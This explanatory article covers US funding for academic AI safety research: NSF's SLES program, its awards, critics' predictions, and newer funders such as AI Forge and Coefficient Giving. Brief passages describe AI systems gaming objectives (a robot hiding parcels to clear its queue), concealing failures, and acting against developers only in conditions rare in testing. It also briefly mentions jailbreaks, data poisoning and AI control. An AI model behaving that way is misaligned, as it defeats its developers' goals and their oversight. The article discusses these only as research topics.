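# Writing academic grant proposals for AI safety: the NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program and its successors

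## How the NSF program was set up and what it would fund

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) was a US National Science Foundation (NSF) program that funded research on the safety of systems with machine-learning parts, such as self-driving cars and chatbots. NSF took proposals in 2023 and 2024, in partnership with two philanthropic organizations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and planned to spend $20 million. Both deadlines have passed and NSF has archived the call for proposals, but it is still worth reading because NSF specified in it what it would accept as research on AI safety.

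### How NSF chooses what to fund

Congress established NSF in 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* describes the agency as a major source of federal money for university research, especially in the social sciences, mathematics and computer science. Its Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) supports fundamental research and education in computer science, information science and computer engineering, according to NSF's *About CISE*. Three CISE divisions ran SLES together.

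An NSF grant usually begins with a solicitation, a document that states what the funder will fund, the terms and the deadline. A university submits a proposal on behalf of the principal investigator (PI), the researcher who leads the project and is responsible for it. The proposal goes to a program officer, the NSF scientist who picks reviewers, weighs their advice and recommends which proposals to fund. The reviewers often meet as a review panel, a group of outside experts who rate and discuss a batch of proposals. They judge every proposal on its intellectual merit, which is its potential to advance knowledge, and its broader impacts, which are its potential to benefit society. A proposal has to address both.

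NSF told applicants in the program's solicitation, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), to expect three to ten outside reviewers as a rule. The program officer uses the reviewers' advice to make a recommendation, and a division director acts on it. Only a grants officer can then commit NSF to an award, and a PI who hires someone earlier does so at their own risk. NSF aims to give an answer within six months, and the PI receives the reviews word for word, without the reviewers' names. The number of reviews may be lower today. Zegura and Dolinskaya told researchers in a later letter from CISE's leadership that program officers now have more discretion over how many reviews they need before a decision.

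### Origin and partners

NSF posted the solicitation on February 27, 2023, after a year of negotiation, according to the account that circulated among AI safety researchers at the time. Open Philanthropy recommended granting NSF $5 million to pass on to research projects, a quarter of the planned $20 million. On November 18, 2025, Open Philanthropy announced its new name, Coefficient Giving. It described its close partner Good Ventures as the charitable foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

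The partners seem to have come to the program with different worries. Open Philanthropy placed its grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", while NSF's starting point was closer to ordinary engineering. Michael Littman, who directed one of the three CISE divisions, told Federal News Network that the open problem was software that stays safe after deployment, while it continues to adapt to new data. The outlet compared this with the safety principles behind bridges and airplanes, except that engineers try to slow a bridge's decay, whereas NSF hoped for systems that improve with more data.

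*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania for SLES investigators, describes the safety of autonomous control and robotics as the program's "catalyst". It also says that most of the investigators have backgrounds in control theory, cyber-physical systems (computers that run physical machinery) or formal methods, which prove mathematically what a program can and cannot do.

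The solicitation reflects both backgrounds. Its first sentence describes AI systems growing in size, acquiring new capabilities and entering high-stakes settings, much like the abstract of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a machine learning research agenda. NSF does not cite that paper, so the resemblance only suggests an influence. The solicitation's later demands for precise specifications and rigorous evidence would be familiar to formal methods researchers.

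NSF managed the peer review and chose the awards, while Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could only observe. They had access to the proposals, unattributed reviews and panel summaries, and NSF agreed to share the annual and final reports of funded projects with them. Grantees had to acknowledge both organizations' funding in their publications. Employees of the two organizations could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support.

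The published terms gave Open Philanthropy's staff no vote on the proposals, though some people in the AI safety community have supposed that they helped to evaluate them. If the partners influenced the selection, they probably did so mostly through the wording of the solicitation, which NSF described as building on the joint goals of all three organizations. Applicants were therefore writing for academic reviewers whom NSF had picked, regardless of where the money came from.

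### Money, deadlines and eligibility

The deadlines were May 26, 2023 and January 16, 2024, and NSF planned to spend $10 million on about nine awards for each. A Foundation project could receive up to $800,000 over at most three years, and a Synergy project could receive $800,001 to $1.5 million over at most four. NSF expected to make up to five Foundation awards and up to four Synergy awards per deadline. Nine awards at the maximum size would total $10 million, so the agency seems to have budgeted for applicants who ask for the maximum. NSF later announced $10.9 million for the first awards.

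The ceilings average about $267,000 a year for a Foundation project and $375,000 for a Synergy project. They applied to the total budget, including indirect costs, which pay for the university's overheads rather than the project itself. A PI at a university with a high overhead rate therefore had less to spend on students and equipment. The solicitation placed no special limit on indirect costs, but it did forbid voluntary cost sharing, so a rich university could not make its proposal more attractive by promising to add its own money.

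Every project needed a plan to validate its methods through simulation, prototyping and integration with real systems, which could be small-scale. Proposals for the larger Synergy grants also had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system, and NSF would return without review any that did not.

Only accredited US colleges and universities, including community colleges, and US non-profits with direct ties to research or education, such as independent laboratories and professional societies, could apply. Companies and researchers without an institution could not submit proposals. Companies could join one, however, and the solicitation's sample list of project personnel includes an unpaid collaborator from a corporation. Work at an overseas branch campus of a US university needed special justification.

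A university could submit any number of proposals. An individual could take part in only one proposal per deadline, in any role from PI to consultant, and could hold a senior role on no more than two awards over the life of the program. There was no preliminary round, and applicants for the first deadline had about three months after the solicitation was posted to submit a full proposal. NSF held a webinar to explain the solicitation and answer researchers' questions.

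### What NSF counted as safety research

Machine learning developers normally train a model on one set of examples and score it on another, fixed set. In making the technical case for the program, NSF argued that a fixed test set offers only limited assurance once a system meets unprecedented conditions.

If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. Ten thousand clean tests therefore cannot rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a failure rate of about 1 in 3,300. For a system that makes thousands of decisions a day, that could mean a failure every day. The bound also holds only if the conditions of use match the conditions of the test, and it does not cover out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs or conditions unlike those in the model's training data.

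Checking every possible input would close the gap, but NSF conceded that this may be difficult, if not impossible. According to *Science of Safe AI*, current verification tools can prove that small, bounded changes to an input leave a neural network's output the same. Researchers try these tools on ACAS Xu, a family of networks for preventing mid-air collisions between drones and other aircraft. The tools scale poorly, and their guarantees depend on assumptions about the environment. Statistical methods suit complex systems better, but *Science of Safe AI* notes that they can miss rare events and rely on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold in practice.

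NSF said researchers would often have to establish safety using systematically generated data from operating environments that were realistic "yet appropriately pessimistic". For a self-driving car, this might mean simulating fog, glare and erratic pedestrians more often than they occur on real roads.

Generated data won't cover hazards that nobody has thought of. For these "unknown unknowns," NSF wanted better monitoring of both the system's surroundings and its own behavior, including after deployment. For example, a monitor might step in when a flying drone comes within a set distance of a wall. Rules like this are easy to check, but a medical model's wrong diagnosis is much harder to detect as it happens, because nobody yet has the right answer to compare it with.

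NSF was also open to interpretability research. It wrote that safety may in some instances require methods for reverse-engineering and interpreting a model's internal logic, to find behavior that black-box testing (supplying inputs and looking at outputs) could not reveal. It also invited methods that adapt this logic directly.

NSF's list of undesirable behaviors offers the clearest opening for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The list begins with overt blunders such as prediction errors and crashes, then turns to silent failures. A system may report unjustified confidence on out-of-distribution inputs, or it may fail by "competently achieving unintended objectives". For example, a warehouse robot rewarded for clearing its queue of parcels might learn to tip them behind a shelf. The robot is skilled and nothing in it is broken,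 so more accuracy would only make it better at the wrong task. NSF repeated the phrase about unintended objectives in its invitation to the webinar, which suggests that it was deliberate.

The solicitation included alignment but did not make it central. NSF listed several notions of safety: robustness, reliability amid uncertainty, resilience to rare and extreme events ("tail-risks"), safe generalization to unseen domains and reliability under human error. It did not list unintended objectives, although it said that the list was not complete. Eligible systems included those used in medicine, criminal justice, finance and autonomous machines, as well as "foundational learning-based systems" that others may later apply in many domains, a description that fits large language models.

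NSF wanted a safety specification for every system, stating precisely what the system must not do, under which conditions and with what error bound. Researchers had to supply rigorous evidence that the system met the specification, through analysis backed by experiment, mathematical proof or both. A reviewer can check a claim such as "The drone comes within a meter of a wall on fewer than one flight in a million, in winds below a stated speed," whereas "The model should be harmless" would not qualify as it stands. Every proposal had to address these demands in four required sections. NSF also asked for principles that apply beyond a single problem, and for progress on both the design of safe systems and the methods for reasoning about their safety. It would consider the program a success if developers could explain informally why a system was safe to deploy in an unpredictable environment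 and then back the explanation with rigorous evidence.

### What NSF ruled out

The program excluded projects that applied existing machine learning methods without addressing safety characteristics such as robustness, uncertainty or changing conditions. It also excluded work on learning-enabled systems that did not also focus on their safety. For example, a new tool for predicting sepsis would not qualify merely because hospitals are high-stakes settings.

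NSF also excluded proposals that increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of improving standard performance measures, such as accuracy. Readers in the AI safety community immediately disagreed about how much this excluded. Some thought it barred research with large "capabilities externalities", meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful as a side effect. That would have mattered to people who worry that safety research can speed up the development of dangerous systems. Others replied that the clause excludes only work that makes a system safer by making it more competent on the usual measures. On their reading, NSF could still fund research that improves a model's situational awareness (its grasp of what it is and its circumstances), or tools for understanding models, even if those tools turn out to be more useful for building models than for making them safe.

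The narrower reading fits the text better. The clause concerns how a project produces safety, and NSF did not ask applicants to estimate what else their results might make possible. It even invited methods for "improving the performance" of systems by adapting their internal logic. A proposal whose main product was a more capable model would have struggled, since it also had to focus on safety. But a proposal with a real safety aim and a large side benefit for capabilities could pass, and applicants who cared about the distinction had to enforce it themselves.

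The last exclusion was research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries. Researchers could propose to study snow that hides a stop sign from a car's camera, but not stickers that an attacker puts on the sign to fool the camera. Read plainly, the rule also excluded work on jailbreaks, the prompts with which users get a chatbot past its safeguards, and on data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. NSF gave no reason in the solicitation, though Littman mentioned in the same interview that the agency had other programs for AI and computer security. The wording seems to leave room for research on a system that works against its operators, because NSF asked for monitoring of anomalous system behavior and the exclusion concerns threats to the system. By February 2025 the researchers involved already found the boundary awkward. One of the four working groups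 at the Pennsylvania workshop dealt with attacks and defenses, and participants counted safety against adversaries among the basic types of safety.

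## What the program funded, and whether it reached alignment research

NSF announced the first SLES awards on October 31, 2023. It had planned to fund about nine projects but funded 11, for a total of $10.9 million, or about $1 million each. Most of the researchers work on robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world. Two of the 11 projects are mainly about generative AI, and only a few in either round come close to what the AI safety community means by alignment.

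### The first round

The projects NSF summarized in its announcement fall into seven groups by main method or system. This grouping takes some judgment, since several projects would fit in two.

| Main subject | Projects | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising or adapting robots and vehicles as they run | 3 | Princeton; Illinois and South Carolina; Pennsylvania and Berkeley |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 2 | Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania |
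| Generative models | 2 | Harvard; UCLA and Illinois |
| Out-of-distribution detection | 1 | Wisconsin-Madison |
| Power grids | 1 | Virginia Tech and Berkeley |
| Stress tests for self-driving cars | 1 | Virginia |
| Verification of autonomous systems | 1 | Nebraska-Lincoln and Augusta |

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The Michigan group uses a distributional version, which estimates the whole spread of possible rewards, not just the average. This matters for safety because a system with a good average can still fail disastrously on rare occasions. For example, a robot that earns 11 points in 99 percent of runs and loses 89 in the rest has the same average as one that always earns 10.

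Harvard's project is plainly about generative AI, since NSF named ChatGPT in the summary. The UCLA-Illinois project is about "sequential generation", which covers models that produce their output piece by piece, as language models do. The agenda for the 2025 meeting of SLES investigators, in the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, supports this reading because it lists a talk on sequential generative models by Cho-Jui Hsieh of UCLA. The UCLA-Illinois project is the only first-round project that NSF described as helping to align AI systems with human values.

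Fuller descriptions of two other projects do not change the count of two. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* covers vehicles, robots and industrial automation, and the GRASP Lab's *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* covers systems that navigate unknown environments. For the remaining projects, the count relies on NSF's summaries, which are one or two sentences long and could omit a side project on language models. This is a particular concern for the Wisconsin project, whose methods are not tied to any one kind of machine.

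### Four projects in more detail

At Wisconsin, Sharon Li and colleagues set out to design learning algorithms that detect out-of-distribution data after deployment. A typical detector scores each input for familiarity and flags those that score too low. Suppose it accepts 95 percent of familiar inputs and catches 70 percent of unfamiliar ones. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, then among 100,000 inputs the detector raises about 5,000 false alarms and 70 correct ones, and its users will probably learn to ignore it. The researchers' task is to separate the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs more cleanly. NSF's summary of the project doesn't include detection rates.

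A good detector would help with unjustified confidence on unfamiliar inputs, one of the silent failures on NSF's list, but it would do little about a system that pursues the wrong objective in familiar conditions.

Nikolai Matni and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania want to make a robot safer by repeatedly revising its design after deployment, according to *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023). Before deployment, they would train the robot on hazards they can foresee, by randomizing its training environments or searching for the worst conditions it is likely to meet. After deployment, the robot would monitor itself for situations outside its training, adapt, and collect data for the next round of design. They planned to test this on a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue scenario with unpredictable terrain and weather.

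Matni also wanted a theory of which data is worth collecting. A robot may learn much more about safety from one slip on a patch of oil than from hours of walking on flat ground. Engineers already act on this intuition, but Matni told Mallon they lack a quantitative way to rank data by its value for safety. At the 2025 workshop, Matni spoke on the efficiency of randomized training for controlling an unknown system, so at least that part of the plan went ahead.

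"I'm okay with losing a few robots," Matni said of the learning process. Tolerating failure is sensible for robots, but it is the part of the method that is hardest to apply to the risks alignment researchers worry about most. Designers can learn from a failure if it is visible and recoverable. A very capable AI system might fail in a way that it conceals or that nobody can reverse, and designers might then have no chance to correct the design.

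The Nebraska-Augusta team is developing probabilistic star temporal logic, a language for safety specifications that supports both yes-or-no verdicts and numerical measures of safety. The team plans to try its tools on F1Tenth, a testbed of small autonomous cars, according to the abstract on the grant database FindGrants.

To verify a network, researchers often compute its reachable set, meaning every state the system could get into from a given range of starting points. If none of these states is unsafe, the system meets the specification. Large networks make this set slow to compute, so Weiming Xiang of Augusta split the range of conditions into regions and trained a small network for each, with rules for switching between them.

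Xiang (2025), in workshop slides with the same title as the project, compared this split design with a single network on recordings of human handwriting motions. The single network had 200 hidden neurons, and each of the small ones had 20. For five shapes, Xiang reported the split design's computation time as 0.08 to 3.6 percent of a baseline that the slides do not state. The baseline is apparently the single network, which would make the split design roughly 28 to 1,250 times faster. The split design also gave tighter bounds on where the motion could go. On data from a six-jointed industrial robot, it predicted movements more accurately than the alternatives Xiang compared it with.

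Xiang also studied what happens to safety when engineers compress a network to run on cheaper hardware. The measure is the largest gap between the outputs of the original network *f*₁ and the compressed network *f*₂ over all permitted inputs *X*:

ρ = max ‖*f*₁(*x*) − *f*₂(*x*)‖, for *x* in *X*

If the original network's output always stays further than ρ from anything unsafe, the compressed network is also safe and doesn't need to be verified from scratch. Xiang tested eight compression methods on two image classifiers, the larger with 16 trainable layers. This is real progress on verification, but the networks are far smaller than a language model, and *Science of Safe AI* concedes that strong formal bounds are difficult to achieve for language models in practice.

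Harvard's researchers proposed mathematically rigorous checks and fail-safes to keep generative models behaving as intended. At the workshop, Hanlin Zhang of Harvard presented a negative result titled "The Impossibility of Strong Watermarking". A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output that lets a detector identify it as AI-made. A strong watermark would survive every attempt to remove it that preserves the output's quality. But an attacker who can make small changes to a text, and can tell whether each new version is as good as the last, may keep making changes until the pattern is gone.

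An impossibility result has no success rate, but it can stop governments and companies from relying on a safeguard that will fail. This result has less to do with alignment, because the danger comes from people misusing the output rather than from a model with the wrong goals. It is also close to the security research that NSF had excluded.

### The second round

The second round, which had a January 2024 deadline, is harder to reconstruct because the number of awards and the total funding are uncertain. The workshop agenda and the records of three awards give a partial picture.

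All three records concern physical machines. Tianyi Zhang of Purdue is developing tools that construct near-collision traffic scenarios, find the faulty module in a self-driving car's software and repair it, according to CPS-VO's *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles*. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* lists an award of $1,499,417, just under the program's $1.5 million ceiling, for robots that help older people live at home.

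Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of Georgia Tech received $400,000, as the university reported in *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. The award funds one part of a joint project, so the project's total funding is probably larger. Vamvoudakis combines two kinds of reinforcement learning in a system that uses a learned model of its environment to predict how well a safe policy will behave, and adjusts its actions to match.

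The workshop agenda lists 21 short talks by SLES investigators. Nine or ten don't match any first-round project, so they probably come from the second round. Their topics include graph neural networks, teams of robots, and the long-term safety of people and AI systems that influence each other.

One of these talks, *Efficient Model Editing for Safe Information Localization and Stitching* (Zhao, 2025), was about large models. It used task vectors. A task vector is the difference between a model's parameters after and before fine-tuning on a task, τ = θ_new − θ_original. Adding a weighted sum of several task vectors to the original model gives it several abilities at once. Zhao looked for sparse task vectors, which change only a small share of the parameters. If a behavior depends on few parameters, developers can more easily add or remove it.

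Two other projects come closer to alignment. Daniel Brown of Utah spoke on guarantees for systems that learn their objective (a reward function) under uncertainty. Sandhya Saisubramanian of Oregon State spoke on refining an agent's specification to align its norms with those of people. Both subjects bear on whether a system has the right objective. Including the Harvard and UCLA-Illinois projects, four of about 20 identifiable projects overlap with alignment on a fairly generous reading.

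The awards therefore show no clear shift towards language models, but the workshop does, because its organizers deliberately invited researchers in machine learning theory and natural language processing. Participants then recommended work on AI agents that use tools, groups of agents, and models such as DeepSeek-R1 that reason at length before answering.

### What supporters and critics had predicted

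AI safety researchers were already arguing in early 2022 about how NSF money would affect their field. NSF had asked the public to suggest topics for its Convergence Accelerator, a different program, and a group of researchers organized responses in favor of AI safety. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who first proposed the effort, said that a coordinated response to an earlier request had led NSF to choose disinformation as a topic and spend $9 million on it, including some on her own research.

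Supporters expected millions of dollars in new grants, but many cared more about the status the grants would give AI safety. Academics treat an NSF grant as a sign that a subject is legitimate, so the grants might draw in researchers who would never apply to a philanthropic fund. Supporters also pointed out that philanthropic money for AI safety might not last.

Critics replied that the field was short of good applicants, not money. They thought NSF would take more than six months to evaluate proposals, and that its reviewers might have prestigious qualifications but little understanding of the problem. They also thought strong safety researchers would apply elsewhere, so the grants would go to academics in neighboring fields who could reframe their existing work as safety, which would dilute the field. Oliver Habryka, who leads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, thought NSF's involvement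 was likely net-negative, given the abundance of funding and people's bad experiences with government-funded research. Another participant worried that a large academic field would settle on the current framing of the problem and be slow to adopt a better one.

Although the two sides were discussing a different program, SLES involved the same agency, subject and kind of review, so it is a reasonable test of their predictions. The campaign took place at about the time NSF's talks with Open Philanthropy began, but the timing does not show that one led to the other.

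### How the predictions held up

Supporters were right that the program brought in new money, although some of it was not new to AI safety. Open Philanthropy could have given its $5 million, a quarter of the planned total, directly to alignment researchers. By a strict standard, the program should have funded relevant research worth at least as much as Open Philanthropy's contribution. If Open Philanthropy covered a quarter of the first round, it paid about $2.7 million. Two generative AI projects of average size cost about $2 million, which is less than that. Counting the Wisconsin project as well brings the total to about $3 million, which is slightly more. These figures are rough because NSF's announcement does not give the size of each award, and a result that depends on one project is weak evidence for either side.

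The critics were somewhat too pessimistic about NSF's speed. NSF announced the first awards 158 days after the deadline. The three second-round projects began seven and a half to eight and a half months after that round's deadline, though NSF may have approved them some time before they began.

Their prediction about reviewers is difficult to test because NSF does not publish its reviews or the proposals it declines. The scarcity of alignment projects could reflect the reviewers' preferences or a scarcity of alignment proposals. In 2022 some participants suggested steering NSF towards mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of models, because it seemed concrete enough to keep academics on topic. The solicitation invited such work, but none of NSF's first-round summaries mentions it.

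The charge of relabelling has the most support. Most of the investigators come from neighboring fields, as the critics had predicted. *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, the Georgia Tech award's abstract on CPS-VO, begins with phrases taken almost directly from the solicitation, including that fixed test sets provide "only limited assurance". Vamvoudakis had also just won $480,000 from the Army Research Office for related work on autonomous decision-making. Naira Hovakimyan, who leads the Illinois-South Carolina project, is working with a former postdoc from her lab, according to the University of Illinois. Their system builds on Simplex, an established design in control engineering in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a more complex one runs into problems.

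The research is still about safety, despite the borrowed phrases and old collaborators. Control engineers were trying to prevent crashes long before NSF offered them money under this heading, and NSF's solicitation asked for the specifications and proofs they specialize in. The critics' real objection is that the research addresses a different safety problem from the one they wanted to solve, and the award list largely supports that.

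How much the difference matters depends on whether the methods carry over. Some prominent AI researchers think they might. *Science of Safe AI* cites *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with formal safety guarantees by Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, including verification specialists. If that approach succeeds, the Nebraska-Augusta work on specification languages and faster verification could be more relevant to alignment than its subject suggests. For now, the gap between a 200-neuron network and a language model is a good reason to doubt that the methods will carry over.

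The evidence on prestige and recruitment is weaker. NSF's director at the time, Sethuraman Panchanathan, publicly called safety "paramount to the responsible expansion and evolution of AI", the kind of endorsement supporters wanted. The workshop also brought together control theorists and people who study language models, but neither this nor Panchanathan's statement shows that anyone changed fields.

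It is also unclear what the funded researchers would have done without the program. Vamvoudakis and Hovakimyan might well have continued similar work with other grants, while Matni's theory of safety-relevant data or Harvard's work on generative models may have depended more on the program. A proper test would compare the later papers of successful applicants with those of applicants who narrowly missed out. But only NSF has the list of unsuccessful applicants, and some second-round projects run until September 2027.

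## Choosing a funder: NSF, AI Forge or an effective-altruism-aligned foundation

NSF has not reopened SLES, so a university researcher with a safety project has three main alternatives as of December 2026. The first is NSF's standing program for core computing research, whose terms are in *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025). The second is AI Forge, which NSF and the US military's research agency DARPA announced in June 2026, and which pays universities for AI research related to national security. The third is an effective-altruism-aligned funder, a philanthropy that chooses grants by their expected effect on large-scale risks.

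Coefficient Giving is one such funder. The table uses the terms of its $40 million call for technical safety research, *Request for Proposals* (2025). The call has closed, but it describes in detail what this kind of funder looks for.

| | Future CoRe | AI Forge | Coefficient Giving's 2025 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next opportunity | Target date of February 4, 2027 | New calls about every six months | None announced |
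| Who may apply | US universities, research non-profits and tribal nations | US universities and military academies, with a citizen or permanent resident as PI | Organizations and individuals, including graduate students |
| First application | Full proposal | Five-page abstract, then a pitch | 300 words, then a full proposal |
| Size and duration | Up to $1 million over at most four years | Up to $1.5 million in the first cycle, over 12 months | Usually $50,000 to $5 million; six months to two years for a single project |
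| Who decides | NSF staff, advised by outside reviewers | The program's Governing Council | The foundation's staff |
| Time to decision | Six months is the goal, but waits can be much longer | No published figure | Two weeks for a first reply, then about two months from the full proposal |
| Indirect costs | No special limit | Allowed within the cap | At most 10 percent of direct costs |
| What the applicant must argue | The work adds to knowledge and benefits society | The work meets a published national security challenge | The work reduces the risk from misaligned AI |

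### Future CoRe and EAGER

Future CoRe (NSF 25-543) has eleven programs, none dedicated to AI safety. A safety project therefore competes with other computing research, and its methods largely determine which program it belongs in. Robust Intelligence, which funds research on intelligent systems in complex, realistic settings, is the natural choice for most work on alignment, interpretability or out-of-distribution detection. Software and Hardware Foundations covers verification, so it would suit a project like the Nebraska-Augusta one. Cyber-Physical Systems covers robots and vehicles, the subject of most SLES awards. Human-Centered Computing might fund a study of whether people who supervise an AI system notice its mistakes. A proposal to prove theorems like Harvard's watermarking result could go to Algorithmic Foundations.

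If a project spans several programs, the applicant lists their acronyms in the title, with the most relevant first, as in "RI: SHF: Title". Program officers then consider reviewing the proposal jointly.

Although the ceiling is $1 million, NSF describes typical projects as costing $150,000 to $250,000 a year for three or four years, and discourages budgets above $300,000 in any year. It planned to spend up to $280 million a year on 400 to 600 awards, an average of $467,000 to $700,000 each. NSF clearly does not expect most applicants to ask for the maximum, whereas it seems to have expected that with SLES.

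Future CoRe has no hard deadlines, but a proposal that misses a target date may miss that cycle's review panel. A person can take a senior role in at most two proposals to the program in any 12 months, and NSF returns any proposal over this limit without reviewing it. NSF places no restrictions on who may serve as PI.

Applicants should check that NSF 25-543 is still in force before they start writing. On August 17, 2026, NSF released 12 new funding opportunities worth over $1.5 billion, some with up to five years of support. Brian Stone, who is performing the duties of NSF's director, wrote in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (2026) that the agency was consolidating its funding opportunities and would announce more changes in the following weeks and months.

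NSF also offers smaller EAGER grants (Early-concept Grants for Exploratory Research) for ideas too untested for a full proposal. An EAGER grant could pay for a first test of whether an interpretability method works on larger models. Researchers have to approach a program officer before applying, and NSF staff usually decide without outside reviewers. The current limit on grant size is in NSF's Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide. In its August announcement, NSF encouraged researchers to make more use of its existing short-term grants.

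### The odds at NSF

NSF made far fewer awards in fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30. The best figures for computing come from Grant Witness, a nonprofit that tracks US science funding. Agarwal (2026) used its data in *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* and found that CISE had made 474 grants by July 5, 43 percent fewer than the average of 838 by that point in 2021 to 2024. Agarwal works for the Association of American Universities, which has an interest in higher science spending.

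The July figure may exaggerate the full-year fall, because NSF made many awards late. Across the agency, awards were 63 percent below the usual pace on July 5. NSF had made 5,684 awards by August 19 and, based on its internal figures, was on track for about 6,100 by the end of the year, or 46 percent below average, according to Wen Lele's Chinese summary of *Nature*'s reporting, *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (2026). *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) similarly reported a fall of over 40 percent in early September. CISE may also have partly caught up over the summer.

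These figures are counts of awards, not success rates, which also depend on how many people apply. If a program that used to fund one proposal in five makes 43 percent fewer awards and receives the same number of proposals, it will fund about one in nine.

The decline had several causes, some of which may be temporary. An NSF spokesperson told Physics Today, in *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026), that a lapse in federal funding in the fall of 2025 had affected the timing of awards. Wen attributes the decline mainly to $1 billion of NSF's budget that went into a central account, which the core programs could not draw on. NSF also began paying for most new grants in full at the start instead of year by year, so each one used more of the current year's budget. This effect should fade as NSF pays off its older commitments, provided its budget doesn't shrink. The president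 has requested only $3.96 billion for 2027, according to Grant Witness' *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (2026), but Congress, which appropriated $8.75 billion for 2026, does not have to follow the request.

Waiting times have grown as well. One university told the association that its proposals under review had been waiting 207 days on average, and that its successful proposals had taken 395 days. At that pace, a proposal submitted on February 4, 2027 would be funded in early March 2028. A safety researcher should therefore propose a question that will still matter when today's models are out of date.

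### AI Forge

AI Forge is closer to AI safety than any single Future CoRe program. DARPA lists three research thrusts: interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI control, meaning ways to constrain and monitor AI systems that may be misaligned. The adversarial robustness thrust covers the kind of attack research that SLES excluded. However, each abstract has to address one of the challenges that the program publishes for that cycle.

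Each university may submit one abstract per cycle. If a university sends several, the organizers evaluate only the first that meets the rules. The program's site lists 129 participating institutions, so the national field is fairly small, and competition within a large university may be harder than competition nationally. A PI should therefore find out early which colleagues are interested. The PI also needs a letter of endorsement signed by the university's administration. A PI can join another university's team without using up the home university's one submission.

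The Governing Council picks some of the abstracts for a Pitch Day, where the PI or a co-PI presents the project, and then chooses the winners. Riverside Research, which administers the competition, negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.

The PI and any co-PIs must be US citizens or permanent residents. An assistant professor on an H-1B visa can serve as technical lead but not as PI. Foreign participants, including permanent residents, must file extra forms and need approval before taking part in the pitch phase. The PI must also spend at least 20 percent of their time on the project.

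An AI Forge project can receive up to $1.5 million for 12 months, about six times the annual budget of a well-funded Future CoRe project. Applicants estimate their computing needs separately, so computing doesn't come out of the main budget. But a year is too short to support a doctoral student through a degree, and it leaves little time for hiring. The program suits a group that already has the people it needs and could start at once.

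The organizers also expect teams to release their results under a permissive open-source license. This works well for a monitoring tool, but a team that plans to develop new attacks on AI models should consider whether it would be comfortable publishing them.

AI Forge's site shows no active projects or published outcomes yet, so applicants have no winning examples to learn from. Teams that lose can submit a revised idea in a later cycle if it fits that cycle's challenges.

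### What a risk-focused foundation looks for

In its 2025 call, Coefficient Giving listed 21 research areas. It marked eight as favorites, four of them in adversarial machine learning, and set a high bar for three others, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. The foundation acknowledged that the list was biased towards areas its grant evaluators knew, and did not present it as a ranking by importance. Projects had to study large language models or produce insights that could plausibly transfer to them, a requirement most SLES projects would have struggled to meet.

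Coefficient Giving differs from NSF mainly in what an applicant has to justify. NSF asks what a project adds to knowledge and to society, while Coefficient Giving asked how it would help with two scenarios. In the first, AI agents with roughly human-level abilities gain influence in business, government or the military while pursuing goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. In the second, AI systems far surpass human abilities, and the methods that kept earlier systems safe stop working. The foundation called this kind of misalignment speculative but thought researchers could already do useful work on it.

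One of Coefficient Giving's favorite topics is estimating the probability of rare misbehavior from a model's internal activity. Testing alone is a poor way to estimate it, since ruling out a rate of one in 10 million would take about 30 million tests without a failure. An applicant proposing a better method could present it to NSF as an advance in the statistics of rare events, with benefits wherever people rely on neural networks. The same applicant would explain to Coefficient Giving that an AI system might act against its developers only in situations that are rare in testing but common after deployment.

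The two funders could rank the same experiments very differently. Academic reviewers may like an elegant method that works only on small networks, but it may be of little use to a funder worried about the most capable models. A crude monitor that catches misbehaving agents might interest that funder but not academic reviewers. In its section on model transparency, Coefficient Giving said it was open to everything from "useful kludges" to new ideas.

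A foundation interested in catastrophic risk still scrutinizes the research itself. When an applicant asked what commonly goes wrong in proposals, Coefficient Giving's staff named four failings that would also hurt an NSF proposal: ignoring the eligibility criteria, not distinguishing the project from earlier work, showing a poor understanding of that work, and giving no evidence that the team had carried out machine learning projects before. They suggested that applicants without such experience work with someone who has it.

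### Which philanthropic calls are open

Coefficient Giving appears to have no open call for ordinary technical research projects. Its call for AI governance research, *Request for Proposals: AI Governance*, closed on January 25, 2026. The foundation is shifting staff towards finding gaps and filling them itself, and has not decided when to hold another governance round. It still accepts applications for "capacity-building", mainly training, mentorship, events and similar projects. Its *Project Tailwind* is for founders who want to start ambitious safety initiatives. Neither program is a very good fit for a professor with a three-year research plan.

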